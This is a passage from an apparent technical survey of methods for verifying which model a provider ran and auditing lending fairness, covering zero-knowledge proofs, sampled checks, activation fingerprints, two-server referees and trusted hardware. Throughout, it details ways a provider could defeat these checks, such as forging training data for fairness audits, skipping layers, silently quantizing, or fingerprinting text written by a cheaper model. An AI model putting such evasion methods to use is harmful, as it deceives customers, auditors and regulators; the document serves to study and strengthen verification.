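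Solberg measured the effect by comparing each model's top prediction for the next word with that of the original 16-bit version at about 297,000 positions in Wikipedia text. The table also gives scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

| Model | Same top choice, ordinary 8-bit version | Same top choice, integer version | MMLU, original and integer | GSM8K, original and integer |
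|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 95.5% | 86.3% | 83.2% and 81.8% | 88.6% and 88.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.8% | 82.4% | 81.8% and 80.4% | 93.9% and 92.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 95.9% | 88.7% | 79.6% and 78.0% | 92.7% and 91.4% |

The integer versions do almost as well on the tests but often produce different words. If each position had an independent 86.3% chance of matching, a 20-token reply would match in full about 5% of the time. FlashProve's integer model differs from the 16-bit original less often, at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. At 6.8%, again assuming independence, a 100-token reply would match in full less than once in 1,000 tries.

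These estimates are rough, because mismatches are not independent and a model's own replies are probably easier to predict than Wikipedia. But they agree with what Anthropic found when it compared 192 replies from an ordinary floating-point service with the integer model's top choices. None of the replies matched at every token, according to Ticong. The service had honestly used the promised model each time, but it could not have proved any of these replies under the strict test.

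In Solberg's measurements, the 8-bit version of Qwen2.5-32B disagreed with the original at 4.5% of positions, and the integer version disagreed at 13.7%. If the looser test tolerated 13.7% disagreement so that the honest 16-bit service could pass, it would probably also pass a provider that had quietly switched to the 8-bit version.

Part of the accuracy loss is fixable. Solberg found that using 12 bits instead of 8 for queries and keys, the numbers that attention compares, would close 37% of the gap in text prediction for Qwen2.5-32B, but would multiply the proving time by an estimated 1.3 for 4,096 tokens and 1.7 for 16,384. On the two Qwen3 models, choosing better scales closed 23% and 53% of the gap without adding work for the prover.

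### What a provider would have to change

A provider that wants to prove its answers exactly has to serve the integer model to its customers, because the proof does not cover the original model. This requires new serving software. Solberg wrote a program that runs Sable's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B and compared it with SGLang running the ordinary 8-bit model, using 4,096-token prompts and 512-token replies.

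With one request at a time, the integer model generated text slightly faster than the ordinary one, at 27.5 tokens per second against 25.3. With 32 requests at once, it generated text 79% as fast and took 2.7 times as long to process the prompts. Counting both steps, the integer service produced 213 tokens per second and the ordinary one 366, so the provider would lose about 42% of its capacity on such a workload before proving anything. Part of that gap comes from software that Solberg has not yet tuned.

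The provider would also have to retest the integer model, as would a regulator that had certified the original. Under Solberg's test conditions, the original Qwen3-32B began 92 of its 1,319 answers to the mathematics problems with step-by-step reasoning ("Okay, let's see"), while the integer version began 527 that way. Their scores differ by only 1.7 percentage points, but a customer would notice the change in behaviour.

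The integer model can also fail to give an answer. Sable's version is undefined if certain internal values go out of range, and an honest prover then has to give up. Solberg ran 3.45 million tokens of ordinary text and 160 deliberately odd texts through each model and found no failures. However, someone who knows the weights could search for an input that causes one, and a provider could use the failure as a pretext for refusing a request. If the model is open, the client can check that the failure is real by running the integer version herself.

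A provider may prefer to keep serving its floating-point model and prove only the replies that match the integer model's. Song argues that this undermines zero knowledge. Whether the two models agree depends on internal values that the proof is supposed to hide, so the client can learn something about those values from each missing proof. FlashProve-Next instead proves random samples of the ordinary floating-point computation, with an allowance for rounding.

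The provider can generate the proof after sending the reply, since the prover needs only the text and the weights. The work can therefore run on separate machines or when demand is low, but the provider has to keep each customer's prompt until its proof is finished.

### Whether anyone uses these proofs

Anthropic expects proofs of inference to have uses beyond exposing a swapped or tampered model. A company could, for example, show that a particular model had reviewed its code for security flaws. Anthropic's post on FlashProve, quoted in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026), also mentions "verifying compliance with AI pacing requirements", meaning limits on how fast companies develop AI. According to UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses*, proofs could also show whether a developer had used a more expensive model than the advertised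 one to improve its benchmark scores.

None of these uses has begun. UA.News, citing TechCrunch, reports that neither Anthropic nor any other lab plans to deploy FlashProve. Anthropic has not announced any integration with its commercial Claude services, and the code's page describes it as an unmaintained research artifact. The system Anthropic runs on its live service, which signs internal token traffic, uses a different method. Sable's code is also free to use, but Solberg presents it as a tool for auditors of open models.

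## Proving fairness while a model is in service

A proof of inference shows an applicant that the committed model made her decision. She still depends on a certificate from a test for evidence that the model is fair. That certificate can mislead her if the population has changed since the test or if the provider knew in advance which people the test would use.

Luck and colleagues showed that someone who knows the audit set in advance can cheat by forging training data. They add each person in the audit set to the training data with a random decision, then add near-copies of that person, each with one detail changed very slightly and labelled by the person's sex. A decision tree trained until it fits all this data gives the audited people random decisions, so men and women in the audit have similar approval rates, but it decides nearly everyone else's case by sex. On three datasets, the gap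 in approval rates between men and women was close to 0 in the audit and close to 1 among other people from the same dataset.

A proof that the provider trained the tree correctly doesn't expose the trick, because the provider did train it correctly. Comparing the training data with the audit data doesn't expose it either. The researchers added extra copies of the audited people's records so that the two sets passed Welch's t-test, which checks whether two samples could have the same average.

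An auditor can avoid this by testing the lender's actual decisions. Under the MPC certificate described earlier, each decision requires a joint computation between the lender and the applicant. If the lender is allowed to see the application, it can instead run the model normally and later prove facts about the run in zero knowledge.

### Auditing answers already given

Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi (2024), in *OATH*, describe a system that does this. The conference version is *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025). For a lender, OATH works as follows:

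1. The lender commits to its model, a calibration dataset and a minimum score for each group. It proves that on this dataset the groups' approval rates differ by no more than a public threshold.
2. An applicant sends a signed application. The lender runs the model and returns its decision, signed together with the application.
3. The applicant checks the signature and sends the auditor a hash of the application and the decision.
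4. At audit time, the lender commits to its record of all applications and decisions, and proves that the gap over all of them is within the threshold.
5. The auditor and the lender draw a random sample of ν records from each group. For each one, the lender proves that the committed model gives this decision and that the record matches the applicant's hash.

The applicant never waits for a proof. If a record and a hash don't match, the honest party can show the auditor the other party's signature. The auditor sees no applications and learns little beyond the size of each group. If the lender chooses an unusually easy calibration dataset in step 1, step 4 will expose the gap among real applicants.

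US credit law generally bars lenders from considering race or sex, so a US lender would probably have to use the same minimum score for everyone instead of separate minimums for each group. The proof would still require data on each applicant's group.

### How many altered answers escape

Suppose the lender has made a million decisions, half of them in each group, and the sample has 3,800 records per group. Each record has a 0.76% chance of being selected. Altering one decision changes the gap by at most 1 in 500,000, and the sample misses all *k* altered decisions with a probability of about 0.9924ᵏ.

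| Decisions altered | Largest change in the gap | Chance that all escape | Upper limit from the OATH proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000002 | 99% | 99.6% |
| 100 | 0.0002 | 47% | 68% |
| 500 | 0.001 | 2.2% | 15% |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.05% | 2.2% |
| 5,000 | 0.01 | 3 in 10¹⁷ | 5 in a billion |

The last column uses the formula that Franzese and colleagues prove. To change the gap by ε, a lender must alter shares of the two groups that add up to at least ε, which means at least ε/2 of one group. The probability that the sample from that group misses every altered record is at most (1 − ε/2)^ν. One passage in the paper gives the 5-in-a-billion figure for ν = 1,000, but the formula gives 0.67%. The 5-in-a-billion figure is for ν = 3,800, the setting used in the experiments.

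The formula is conservative for altered decisions because it leaves out the sample from the other group. But a lender could also misrecord which group an applicant belongs to. Moving an approved applicant's record from the favoured group to the other changes both approval rates. If approvals are rare, this changes the gap almost twice as much as altering one decision, and the formula is close to the true probability.

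The sample has to be balanced because a small group's results are easy to manipulate. If the second group has only 10,000 of the million applicants, altering 100 of its decisions changes the gap by 0.01. A random sample of 7,600 from all the records would miss all 100 about 47% of the time. A sample of 3,800 from the small group would miss all 100 less than once in 10²⁰ tries.

OATH gives a single applicant little protection, since one altered decision goes undetected 99% of the time. But the applicant holds a signed record, so a regulator could require the lender to prove that decision.

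The lender could also improve its figures by inventing applicants. Suppose it has 100,000 applicants in each group and approves 60% of one and 48% of the other. To reduce the gap to 0.05, it could add about 15,600 fake applicants to the second group, with details that its model approves. Every record would pass the checks in step 5. Franzese and colleagues rule this out by assuming that someone authenticates all clients beforehand and that no party colludes with another. A lender that also writes its customers' app could falsify the hashes too, so the auditor would need to know that the app sends the correct ones.

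### What the audit costs

Franzese and colleagues ran OATH with logistic regression on five datasets, simulating all the parties on one laptop. Certification took 10 to 157 seconds, depending on the dataset's size, and each client's query took about a quarter of a second. Auditing 7,600 sampled records took 83 to 85 minutes. The lender spent most of that time converting the hashes into a form that the proof system can use. They also ran OATH with a neural network that had 130 weights.

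For larger networks they estimated the time from the speed of the Mystique proof system. For ResNet-101, an image classifier with 42.5 million weights, they estimated 112 days of computing for a million answers, or 9.7 seconds per answer. Almost all of that time would be spent proving predictions, at 535 seconds each. The 7,600 predictions in the audit would take 47 days, and the 10,358 in the certification would take 64. Proving all million answers would take 17 years.

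The certification could also use a smaller sample, and both steps can run on many machines at once. OATH works with any proof of inference, so newer systems that are faster than Mystique would speed it up too. Its audit time for a large model depends mainly on the number of sampled records and hardly at all on the number of customers.

### Proofs about training, weights and single decisions

Other researchers prove different statements about a hidden model. *Confidential-PROFITT* (Shamsabadi, Wyllie and colleagues, 2023) proves that a provider used a fair training method. *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) certifies the fairness of a model's decision about one person. *FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's weights to compute an upper limit on its unfairness. *AudiFair* (Masserova, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) returns to testing before deployment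 but changes how the test data is chosen.

| System | Models | Reported time | Data behind the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential-PROFITT | Decision trees and random forests | 0.0005 s per answer, plus a proof of each prediction | The provider's training data |
| FairProof | Networks with two very small hidden layers | 1.17 minutes per person on German loan data, 4 minutes for a 130-weight network | The person's own details |
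| FairZK | Logistic regression and fully connected networks | 343 s for 47 million weights | Averages and ranges for a population |
| AudiFair | Decision trees, boosted trees (XGBoost) and neural networks | 42 s for 10,000 people and 100 small trees | A test set generated with coin tossing |

The main objection to such proofs is that whoever chooses the data or the measure of fairness can choose a favourable one. A zero-knowledge proof does not prevent this, because it shows only that a statement is true for the chosen data and measure.

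Confidential-PROFITT is the most exposed to forged data. Its training method limits how much each split in a tree may reveal about a person's group. A split that sends 70% of men and 30% of women to the left reveals much more than one that sends 52% and 48%. But the provider supplies the training data, so it can follow the method on forged data where every split reveals little. Luck and colleagues rate the system as not resistant to forged data. *ZKBoost* extends proofs of training to XGBoost, but its proof also can't show that the training data resembles the people the model will later judge.

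### One applicant's certificate

FairProof doesn't use a dataset, so the provider has none to forge. For each applicant, Yadav and colleagues measure how different a second applicant could be and still be certain to get the same decision, whatever the second applicant's value on the sensitive attribute.

For example, suppose a model approves applicants when

0.6 × income + 0.8 × savings − 0.3 × (1 for a foreign worker, otherwise 0)

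is more than 1, with income and savings measured in standard deviations from the average. An applicant has a value of 1 for both. As a local worker her total is 1.4, so her income and savings would have to move a distance of 0.4 to reach the boundary. As a foreign worker her total is 1.1 and the distance is 0.1. Her certificate is the smaller number, 0.1. If the penalty for foreign workers were 0.5, her status alone would decide the outcome and the certificate would be 0.

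A ReLU network divides the possible inputs into many regions and is linear within each. The provider searches outward from the applicant's region until it reaches a point where the decision changes. It proves in zero knowledge that it searched in the right order and computed the distances from the committed weights. The proof reveals how many boundaries the search examined. To save work, the provider uses a lower bound on each distance that is easier to compute, so the certificate can understate a model's fairness but not overstate it. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not be feasible for larger networks, which have far more boundaries to search.

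The choice of similarity measure can still be abused. Suppose most foreign workers have one type of job and the model refuses people with that job. If job type counts as an ordinary feature, applicants with different jobs are far apart, and the certificate doesn't cover the difference in their treatment. Every applicant could have a large certificate while approval rates for foreign workers and other applicants differ widely. Yadav and colleagues suggest that a domain expert define which applicants count as similar. That expert should work for the regulator rather than the lender.

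### A limit computed from the weights

FairZK replaces test data on individuals with two kinds of statistic, the difference between the groups' averages on each feature and a limit on how far any person may be from their own group's average. Zhang and colleagues suggest taking these from published census data.

The proof then bounds how much a difference between two inputs can grow as it passes through the network. A layer can enlarge the difference by at most a factor called its spectral norm, and ReLU can't enlarge it at all. If two layers have spectral norms of 2 and 1.5, a difference of 0.01 grows to at most 0.03. The second statistic is needed because a ReLU's average output depends on the spread of its inputs as well as their average. The proof takes only 343 seconds for a model with 47 million weights because the provider proves one calculation on the weights and doesn't have to prove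 any predictions.

Zhang and colleagues compare this with 343,000 seconds for OATH on a network of 62,000 weights. The comparison is unfair to OATH, because about two-thirds of its time is spent on a quarter-second exchange with each of a million clients rather than on proofs.

A lender also can't forge individual people, because the proof doesn't include any, but it can argue for statistics that favor it. Census figures for a region may not describe the people who apply to one lender. The limit also doesn't cover an applicant whose income is outside the stated range. In a second setting, the statistics come from a private dataset, so it again matters who chose the data.

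The limit also applies to the gap in average scores, which can differ from the gap in approval rates. The two are the same only if the lender approves each applicant at random, with her score as the probability. Suppose everyone in one group scores 0.51 and everyone in the other 0.49. The gap in average scores is 0.02, but a lender that approves every score above 0.5 approves everyone in the first group and nobody in the second. A regulator could easily mistake a certified limit of 0.02 for a limit on the gap in approval rates.

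### Test data that neither side controls

Two 2024 designs showed how general such audits could be. In ZkAudit, which Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues describe in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, the provider commits to its training data and model and proves that training on the data produced the model. It can then answer an auditor's questions about either and prove each answer. *Verifiable Evaluations of Machine Learning Models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues) describes how to prove that a model with hidden weights earned a stated score on a public test set.

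The order of events matters in both. An auditor using ZkAudit gets a sound check if she chooses her test after seeing the commitments, even though the provider chose the training data. If the test set is public, the provider can prepare for it in advance. Of the nine schemes that Luck and colleagues examined, six were at least partly vulnerable to forged data, three of them because their designers suggest using public datasets.

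AudiFair combines commitments, zero-knowledge proofs and coin tossing to ensure that the provider commits to its model before the test cases are selected. In a basic coin toss, the auditor and the provider each commit to a secret number between 0 and 999,999. They then reveal both numbers, add them and keep the remainder after division by a million. Neither can steer the result, because each had to choose before seeing the other's number. The protocol can use results like this to select the test cases.

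Masserova and colleagues tested AudiFair on data from 10,000 people, with 10 features each. For a model of 100 trees, checking the proof took 2 seconds. They present certification before deployment as an advantage over OATH, which needs real customers and finds unfairness only after it has affected them. But AudiFair draws its test set at random from a pool of people, so if the pool contains only applicants from wealthy districts, the test set will too. The certificate also doesn't cover later changes in who applies, which an OATH audit would pick up. A regulator could use AudiFair before launch and OATH afterwards.

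### Choosing the measure and the period

OATH supports four definitions of fairness, including demographic parity and equalised odds. Three of them require true outcomes, which a lender doesn't have for the people it refused. A lender that chooses the definition after seeing its results can pick one it passes, so the regulator has to fix the definition, the groups and the threshold before the lender commits to its model.

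An audit of live decisions also has to fix the period it covers. Suppose a lender approves one group at a rate 8 percentage points higher than the other from January to June, and the second group at a rate 4 points higher from July to December. If each group has the same number of applicants in both halves, the gap for the year is 2 points. The lender would pass an annual audit with a threshold of 5 points but fail an audit of the first six months. The auditor could announce the dates only after the decisions have been made, so that the lender could not plan its discrimination around them.

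## Cheaper checks: sampling, re-execution and trusted hardware

An audit can save work by proving only a sample of a lender's decisions, but each proof still covers every step of the computation, so it takes a lot of computing. A provider that swaps in a smaller model gets almost every step wrong, so a verifier could catch it by checking only a few steps. The verifier could also avoid proofs by having someone else rerun the model or by trusting the chip that ran it. These methods all save a lot of work but give up part of the guarantee.

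### One path through the network

Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, describe a protocol in which the client checks a single chain of steps from the answer back to the question. The provider publishes a Merkle commitment to its weights in advance. For each question:

1. The provider runs the model and puts all its activations, the values that the neurons compute, into a Merkle tree. It sends the root along with the answer.
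2. The client sends a random number, which selects one value in the output layer.
3. The provider opens that value, all the values in the previous layer that feed into it, and the weights that connect them.
4. The client recomputes the value and compares.
5. The random number selects one of the values that fed into it, and steps 3 and 4 repeat until the path reaches the input, which the client supplied.

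Suppose a lender has committed to the weights of a small network. On inputs 1 and 2, the network's hidden values are 1·1 + 2·2 = 5 and 3·1 + 4·2 = 11, and its output is their sum, 16. The lender runs another model, whose hidden values are 7 and 10 and whose output is 17, and commits to those values. The output passes the client's check because 7 + 10 = 17. But when she recomputes a hidden value from the committed weights, she gets 5 instead of 7, or 11 instead of 10.

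Checking a path is more complicated than checking one random neuron, but a path visits every layer. Anchuri and colleagues found that a swapped model's activations typically differ from the original's only in the later layers, so a single random neuron would often be one where the two models agree.

For Llama-2-7B on a single graphics card, committing to the activations took 5.8 milliseconds and checking the proof took 12.4 milliseconds. On the same machine, zkLLM took 388 seconds to produce a proof and 2.4 seconds to check it. The sampled proof is larger (about 3.4 MB, compared with 183 KB for zkLLM) because it contains raw activations and weights.

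The protocol's guarantee is much narrower than zkLLM's. It covers only a provider that runs a substantially different model and commits to that model's actual activations. It also assumes that models with very different outputs have very different activations, and that a random path is likely to hit the differences.

Anchuri and colleagues tested these assumptions by experiment. They compared the chat version of Llama-2-7B with the base version, whose weights differ by about 5%. The average difference in activations grew from 0.013 in the first block of layers to 0.267 in the last. They also compared two image classifiers, one trained to tell dogs from cats and the other to tell dogs from squirrels. Across 176,100 random paths on pictures of dogs, the smallest average difference was 0.070.

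These numbers measure the distance from an honest run, which the client doesn't have. She can only test whether the opened values are consistent with each other under the committed weights, so the experiments support her check indirectly. The experiments also don't cover a compressed copy of the advertised model, which is one of the most likely substitutes. Anchuri and colleagues leave quantized models to future work because a cheater could exploit the rounding errors in those models.

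A provider can cheat more easily by running the right model but changing one value. In the small network, the lender could change the hidden value 5 to 9 and report an output of 20. Everything after the change is consistent, so the client notices only if her path goes through that value, which happens half the time. Llama-2-7B represents each token by 4,096 numbers, so her chance of noticing would be at most 1 in 4,096. She would need about 18,900 paths to catch the change 99% of the time. Separate proofs for that many paths would total 64 GB, compared with 14 GB for the model's weights at 16 bits each.

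Anchuri and colleagues acknowledge this limit and leave the general problem open. They suggest that their guarantee extends to any cheat on a model with only two possible answers, because the cheater can only flip the answer. The example above seems to contradict this, since a lender could turn an approval into a refusal by changing one hidden value, and in a wide network most paths would miss that value.

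The protocol also reveals weights and requires the client to take part. If a hash supplied the random number instead of the client, a provider could keep changing its commitment until the path avoided the altered value. The protocol suits a provider that answers many questions and has a reputation to lose, as does the secure-computation check that catches a swap 3/8 of the time.

### Proving a random sample

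FlashProve-Next, a system Song proposes, also checks a sample, but it proves each sampled step in zero knowledge, which hides the weights. The provider runs its usual floating-point software, which records the inputs to every matrix product and attention step. Once the reply is finished, the provider commits to the record. A hash of the commitment and the reply then selects random tokens of the reply and random blocks of the computation, with each block's probability proportional to the amount of computation it requires.

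The provider proves that each selected block is correct to within the rounding error its hardware can cause, and that each selected token follows the committed sampling rule. Each check starts from the recorded inputs, so rounding errors don't build up from one layer to the next.

The number of samples follows from a short calculation. If a fraction s of the work is wrong, one sample misses it with probability 1 − s, and k samples all miss it with probability (1 − s)ᵏ. Because a hash makes the selection, the provider can keep trying for a better one. If it makes Q attempts over the lifetime of the service, the chance that any of them succeeds is at most Q(1 − s)ᵏ. To keep this below ε, the proof needs

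k ≥ ln(Q/ε) / −ln(1 − s)

Song sets Q = 2⁶⁴ and ε = 2⁻⁴⁰, so Q/ε is 2¹⁰⁴. If s is 0.5, each sample halves the chance of a miss, and 104 samples are enough. If s is 0.1, it takes 685 samples. Song reserves half of ε for other ways the proof could fail, which raises the numbers to 105 and 691.

| Fraction s | Samples in each pool | Samples in all three pools | Proving cost relative to s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
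| 0.5 | 105 | 315 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 205 | 615 | 1.95 |
| 0.2 | 327 | 981 | 3.1 |
| 0.1 | 691 | 2,073 | 6.6 |

The three pools are the computation on the prompt, the computation on the reply and the reply's tokens. With a 10,000-token prompt and a 500-token reply, the reply accounts for about 5% of the computation. If these were a single pool, a provider could generate the whole reply with a model that needs less computation and stay well below the threshold.

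A provider can pass the check when the fraction of its work that is wrong is below s. If 10% of the work in one pool is wrong, 105 samples miss it about once in 64,000 attempts, and a provider can compute that many hashes in under a second. Song warns that at the default setting of 0.5, a provider may skip just under half the work on every reply and still be accepted. In practice it would have to skip less, since passing with 49% of the work wrong would take about 2¹⁰² attempts.

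A changed word is therefore hard to catch in a long reply. One token in a 500-token letter is 0.2% of the pool, so 105 samples miss it 81% of the time, even on the first attempt. If the reply is just the token "refuse", that token is the entire pool, so the proof always covers it.

Song also found a way to cheat that sampling alone missed. A provider can skip a layer and record zeros as its inputs, and the recorded step is still correct because zero times any weight is zero. In a test that skipped every other layer, the provider saved 38% of the computation, but only 0.01% of the work counted as wrong. Song therefore counts a step as wrong if any step that led to its inputs, up to three levels back, is wrong. Under this rule, nearly all the work in the test counted as wrong.

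With long texts, a provider can also leave out the earlier words that matter least to attention and stay within the rounding allowance, and checking more samples won't catch this. Song calculates that, for texts of 32,768 tokens, a provider that knew exactly which words to drop could save 33% to 37% of the computation, even with an extra safeguard.

In Song's 1.85 million checks of matrix products and related blocks across five models, honest computation never exceeded the allowance. But PyTorch computes some long sums in 16-bit numbers by default, and in two models the resulting rounding error exceeded the allowance by a factor of up to 39. A provider would have to switch to 32-bit sums. Doing so, and keeping the model's final scores in 32 bits, reduced throughput by 1% to 3%.

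Proving a sample has not yet been faster than proving everything. With all 315 samples, a proof for 152 tokens from Qwen3-0.6B took 3,878 seconds on a consumer graphics card, about 1,000 times as long as generating the text. A later version took 570 seconds on a stronger card, still about 100 times the generation time. It needed only 153 samples because the client supplied the random number, which leaves the provider fewer chances to retry. Sable proves 4,096 tokens from a model 50 times as large in 92.5 seconds, although it doesn't hide the weights.

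The number of samples doesn't depend on the model's size, so the comparison may improve for larger models. Song has proved replies only from models with up to 4 billion parameters, and used six samples for the largest. To limit the total proving work, Song suggests proving at most 1% of replies, chosen at random after the provider has committed to all of them.

### Two servers and a referee

A client can also send the same question to two servers and investigate only if their answers differ. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum developed this approach, called refereed delegation. If at least one server is honest, the client gets the right answer, and she recomputes only one step to find out which server lied.

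Anchuri and colleagues describe a version for neural networks that finds this step by bisection. Both servers number the network's activations in the same order and commit to them. Next to each value, they also commit to a hash of all the values before it. Suppose there are 16 values and the servers disagree about the last one:

1. The client compares their entries for value 8, and they match.
2. The entries for value 12 differ.
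3. The entries for value 10 match.
4. The entries for value 11 differ.

Value 11 is the first disagreement. The hashes match at value 10, so the servers agree on all values up to that point. They therefore computed value 11 from the same inputs, and at most one of them did it correctly. The client recomputes it from the committed weights. Each comparison halves the range, so the search would take only 26 comparisons for the roughly 50 million activations in the Llama-2-7B test.

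*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) compares whole operators, such as one matrix product, instead of single values. A model has few enough operators that each server can send the client a hash for every one, so bisection is unnecessary. The client finds the first hash that differs between the two lists. If the servers disagree about which operation comes next or about its inputs, she can settle the dispute from the model's description and the hashes. If they disagree about the output, she recomputes that operator, which takes about a hundredth of the computation needed to run the model.

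This works only if two honest servers get exactly the same result, which ordinary graphics chips don't guarantee. Arun and colleagues wrote a library, RepOps, that fixes the order in which numbers are added. It made inference 58% slower for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on one type of graphics chip and 218% slower on another with less memory. For a model with 8 billion parameters, it was 98% slower. Two servers running that model with RepOps would together use about four times the computing time of one server without it.

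That still takes much less computation than the fastest cryptographic proofs. However, RepOps worked only on single graphics chips and with 32-bit numbers, while providers usually serve large models on several chips and with numbers of 16 bits or fewer.

The client must also find two servers that won't collude, because she accepts a wrong answer if both lie. Arun and colleagues add that servers may fail together without colluding, for example because they rent space in the same data centre. A lender with a secret model would have to share its weights with the second server. A regulator could run that server if the lender trusted it with the weights.

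### Rerunning the model and comparing

An auditor who has the weights can rerun the model herself. She can process the finished reply in one pass, which is often 3 to 5 times as fast as generating it, according to *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025). But she can't just check for an identical reply, because replies can vary even without random sampling. *DiFR* cites a test in which 1,000 such runs of the same prompt gave 80 different replies.

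The provider can send a fingerprint, a short summary of the model's activations, along with the reply. The auditor computes her own and checks whether the two are close enough. *TopLoc* builds its fingerprint from the 128 largest values in the model's last hidden layer and their positions, and needs 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) used *TopLoc* while training a model on computers belonging to many contributors. Validators could check a contributor's work up to 100 times as fast as the contributor had produced it. They can save further work by checking only random batches, because contributors don't know which ones the validators will check.

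Whether random checks deter cheating depends on the penalty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a contributor earns $1 per batch and could save $0.60 by using a cheaper model. If the validators check 5% of batches and always recognise a bad one, cheating loses money on average only if being caught costs more than $12, so the penalty must exceed $11 on top of the lost $1 payment.

*TopLoc* reports that its method detected changes to the model, the prompt and the numerical precision with 100% accuracy and no false positives. But Karvonen and colleagues write that its single threshold for all models fails to detect small changes such as quantization. When they tuned a detector to each model, *TopLoc*'s fingerprints revealed 4-bit quantization within a few tokens, so the problem seems to be the threshold and not the fingerprint.

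One fingerprinting method multiplies the model's activations by a random matrix that the provider and the auditor share, reducing thousands of numbers to a handful. It detects 4-bit quantization from two tokens and matches the performance of existing methods with 25% to 75% less data.

Better thresholds can't fix one weakness of fingerprints. A provider can write the reply with a model that needs less computation, then run the promised model over the finished text and send a perfect fingerprint. This can save computation, although Karvonen and colleagues argue that it saves nothing because the provider still has to run the promised model. By their own estimate, processing a finished text is 3 to 5 times as fast as writing it. If the substitute model needs a tenth as much computation as the promised one, the provider would still save more than half of the computation.

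The other method, Token-DiFR, avoids this by checking which tokens the model chose. The provider and the auditor use the same random seed, which fixes a random number for every token the model could write next. The model adds this number to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. Suppose "approve" scores 2.0 and "refuse" scores 1.8, and their random numbers are 0.1 and 0.6. The totals are 2.1 and 2.4, so the model should write "refuse". If the lender's letter says "approve", the auditor records a gap of 0.3. Rounding errors usually change the choice only when two totals are almost equal, so an honest provider produces only small gaps. More than 98% of an honest provider's tokens match the auditor's exactly.

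The provider only has to send its reply. But a misconfigured model often also picks the expected token more than 95% of the time, so the auditor has to average the gaps over many tokens. The table shows roughly how many tokens Karvonen and colleagues needed for near-perfect detection. Their measure counts only results with a false-alarm rate of at most 1%.

| Change by the provider | From the words, two 8-billion-parameter models | From the words, Qwen3-30B-A3B on mixed hardware | From their fingerprints |
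|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights | 100–500 tokens | A few thousand | 1–4 tokens |
| 8-bit storage of attention data | 1,000–5,000 | Detected | About 4 tokens for Llama 3.1 8B, up to 20 for Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| Wrong random seed | 100–500 | A few thousand | Not covered |
| Slightly more random choice of words | At most a few thousand | Not reliably detected | Not covered |

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, an auditor who checked 1,000 batches from honest providers would wrongly flag about ten. A single flag therefore justifies collecting more tokens, but not accusing the provider.

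The auditor also has to decide which providers count as honest. When Karvonen and colleagues ran Qwen3-30B-A3B with a different serving program at the same precision, the gaps were as large as those caused by 8-bit storage of attention data. Accepting that program would have meant accepting 8-bit storage too, so they left the program out of the main comparison.

SVIP trains a small additional model on the main model's hidden values. According to Song, it misses less than 5% of cheating attempts and raises false alarms in less than 3% of honest cases. Anchuri and colleagues point out that it needs a trusted intermediary to give users secrets. The intermediary must keep replacing the secrets, because a provider could pose as a user and work them out.

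TopLoc and DiFR don't help an applicant who has neither the lender's weights nor the hardware to run the model. A regulator could use them if the lender shared its weights, and a company could use them to check its own servers for tampering.

### Trusting the chip

Trusted hardware can protect a secret model without a proof. Some processors can run a program in an isolated area, often called an enclave, that the rest of the machine can't read or alter. The chip can then convince a distant client that it is running a particular program, which is called remote attestation:

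1. The chip's maker gives each chip a secret key and certifies the matching public key.
2. When the server loads the program, the chip hashes its code.
3. The client sends a random number. The chip signs it together with the hash and a new public key that belongs to the program.
4. The client checks the signature against the maker's certificate and the hash against the program she expects. She then encrypts her question with the program's key.

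The random number stops the server from replaying an old report. The hash identifies the program, but not necessarily the model, because a program could load any weights it is given. The program also has to hash the weights and compare the result with the root that the regulator signed. Someone the client trusts must also read the program's code, because the chip will attest to a program even if it has a back door.

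Early enclaves ran on ordinary processors, which are slow at neural networks. Slalom, which Tramèr and Boneh presented in 2018, sent the matrix products from the enclave to a faster, untrusted graphics chip. The enclave then checked the results with Freivalds' method.

Suppose a layer's weights have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), with all arithmetic modulo 101. The enclave picks secret random numbers, say 5 and 7, and adds 5 times the first row to 7 times the second, which gives (26, 38). For the input (2, 3), the graphics chip returns (8, 18). The enclave compares 5·8 + 7·18 with 26·2 + 38·3, and both are 166, or 65 modulo 101. If the chip had returned (8, 19), the first sum would have been 173, or 72 modulo 101, and the two would not have matched.

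For a layer with 2,000 × 2,000 weights, each check takes about 4,000 multiplications instead of 4 million. The preparation takes as much work as one ordinary run of the layer, but the enclave can reuse the result for later inputs because it never sends the secret numbers to the graphics chip. Tramèr and Boneh reported that this method was 6 to 20 times as fast as running the whole network in the enclave.

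Newer graphics chips also have a protected mode, so the whole model can run inside it. Song cites measurements by Cai and colleagues on an NVIDIA H100, where the protected mode reduced throughput by 2.9% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15.4% with one. No proof system has overhead nearly this low, and the provider can keep using the same model and serving software.

In exchange, the client has to trust the chip's maker. Anyone who obtained the maker's signing keys could forge attestations for chips that don't exist, and a flaw in the chip's firmware could let the server's owner see or change what the program does. Song adds that such attestations work only on particular graphics chips, not on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips, which some providers use instead.

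Researchers have also published physical attacks that extract secrets from trusted hardware, and a provider under suspicion usually has physical access to its own servers or can get it.

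## Checking a model through its public interface alone

If a provider offers no attestation, commitment, proof or activation fingerprint, a customer can only send questions and read the replies. She can still learn something about the model by comparing the replies with those of a copy she trusts.

### Comparing two sets of replies

The customer has to compare how often each reply occurs rather than compare single replies, because a language model normally draws its words at random and even an honest service will often answer differently from the copy. In a two-sample test, she collects a set of replies from each source and calculates how likely the two sets would be to differ at least this much if both came from the same distribution.

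Suppose she asks each source 100 times to name a random colour.

| Reply | Trusted copy | Service | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 60 | 40 | 50 |
| Green | 30 | 35 | 32.5 |
| Red | 10 | 25 | 17.5 |

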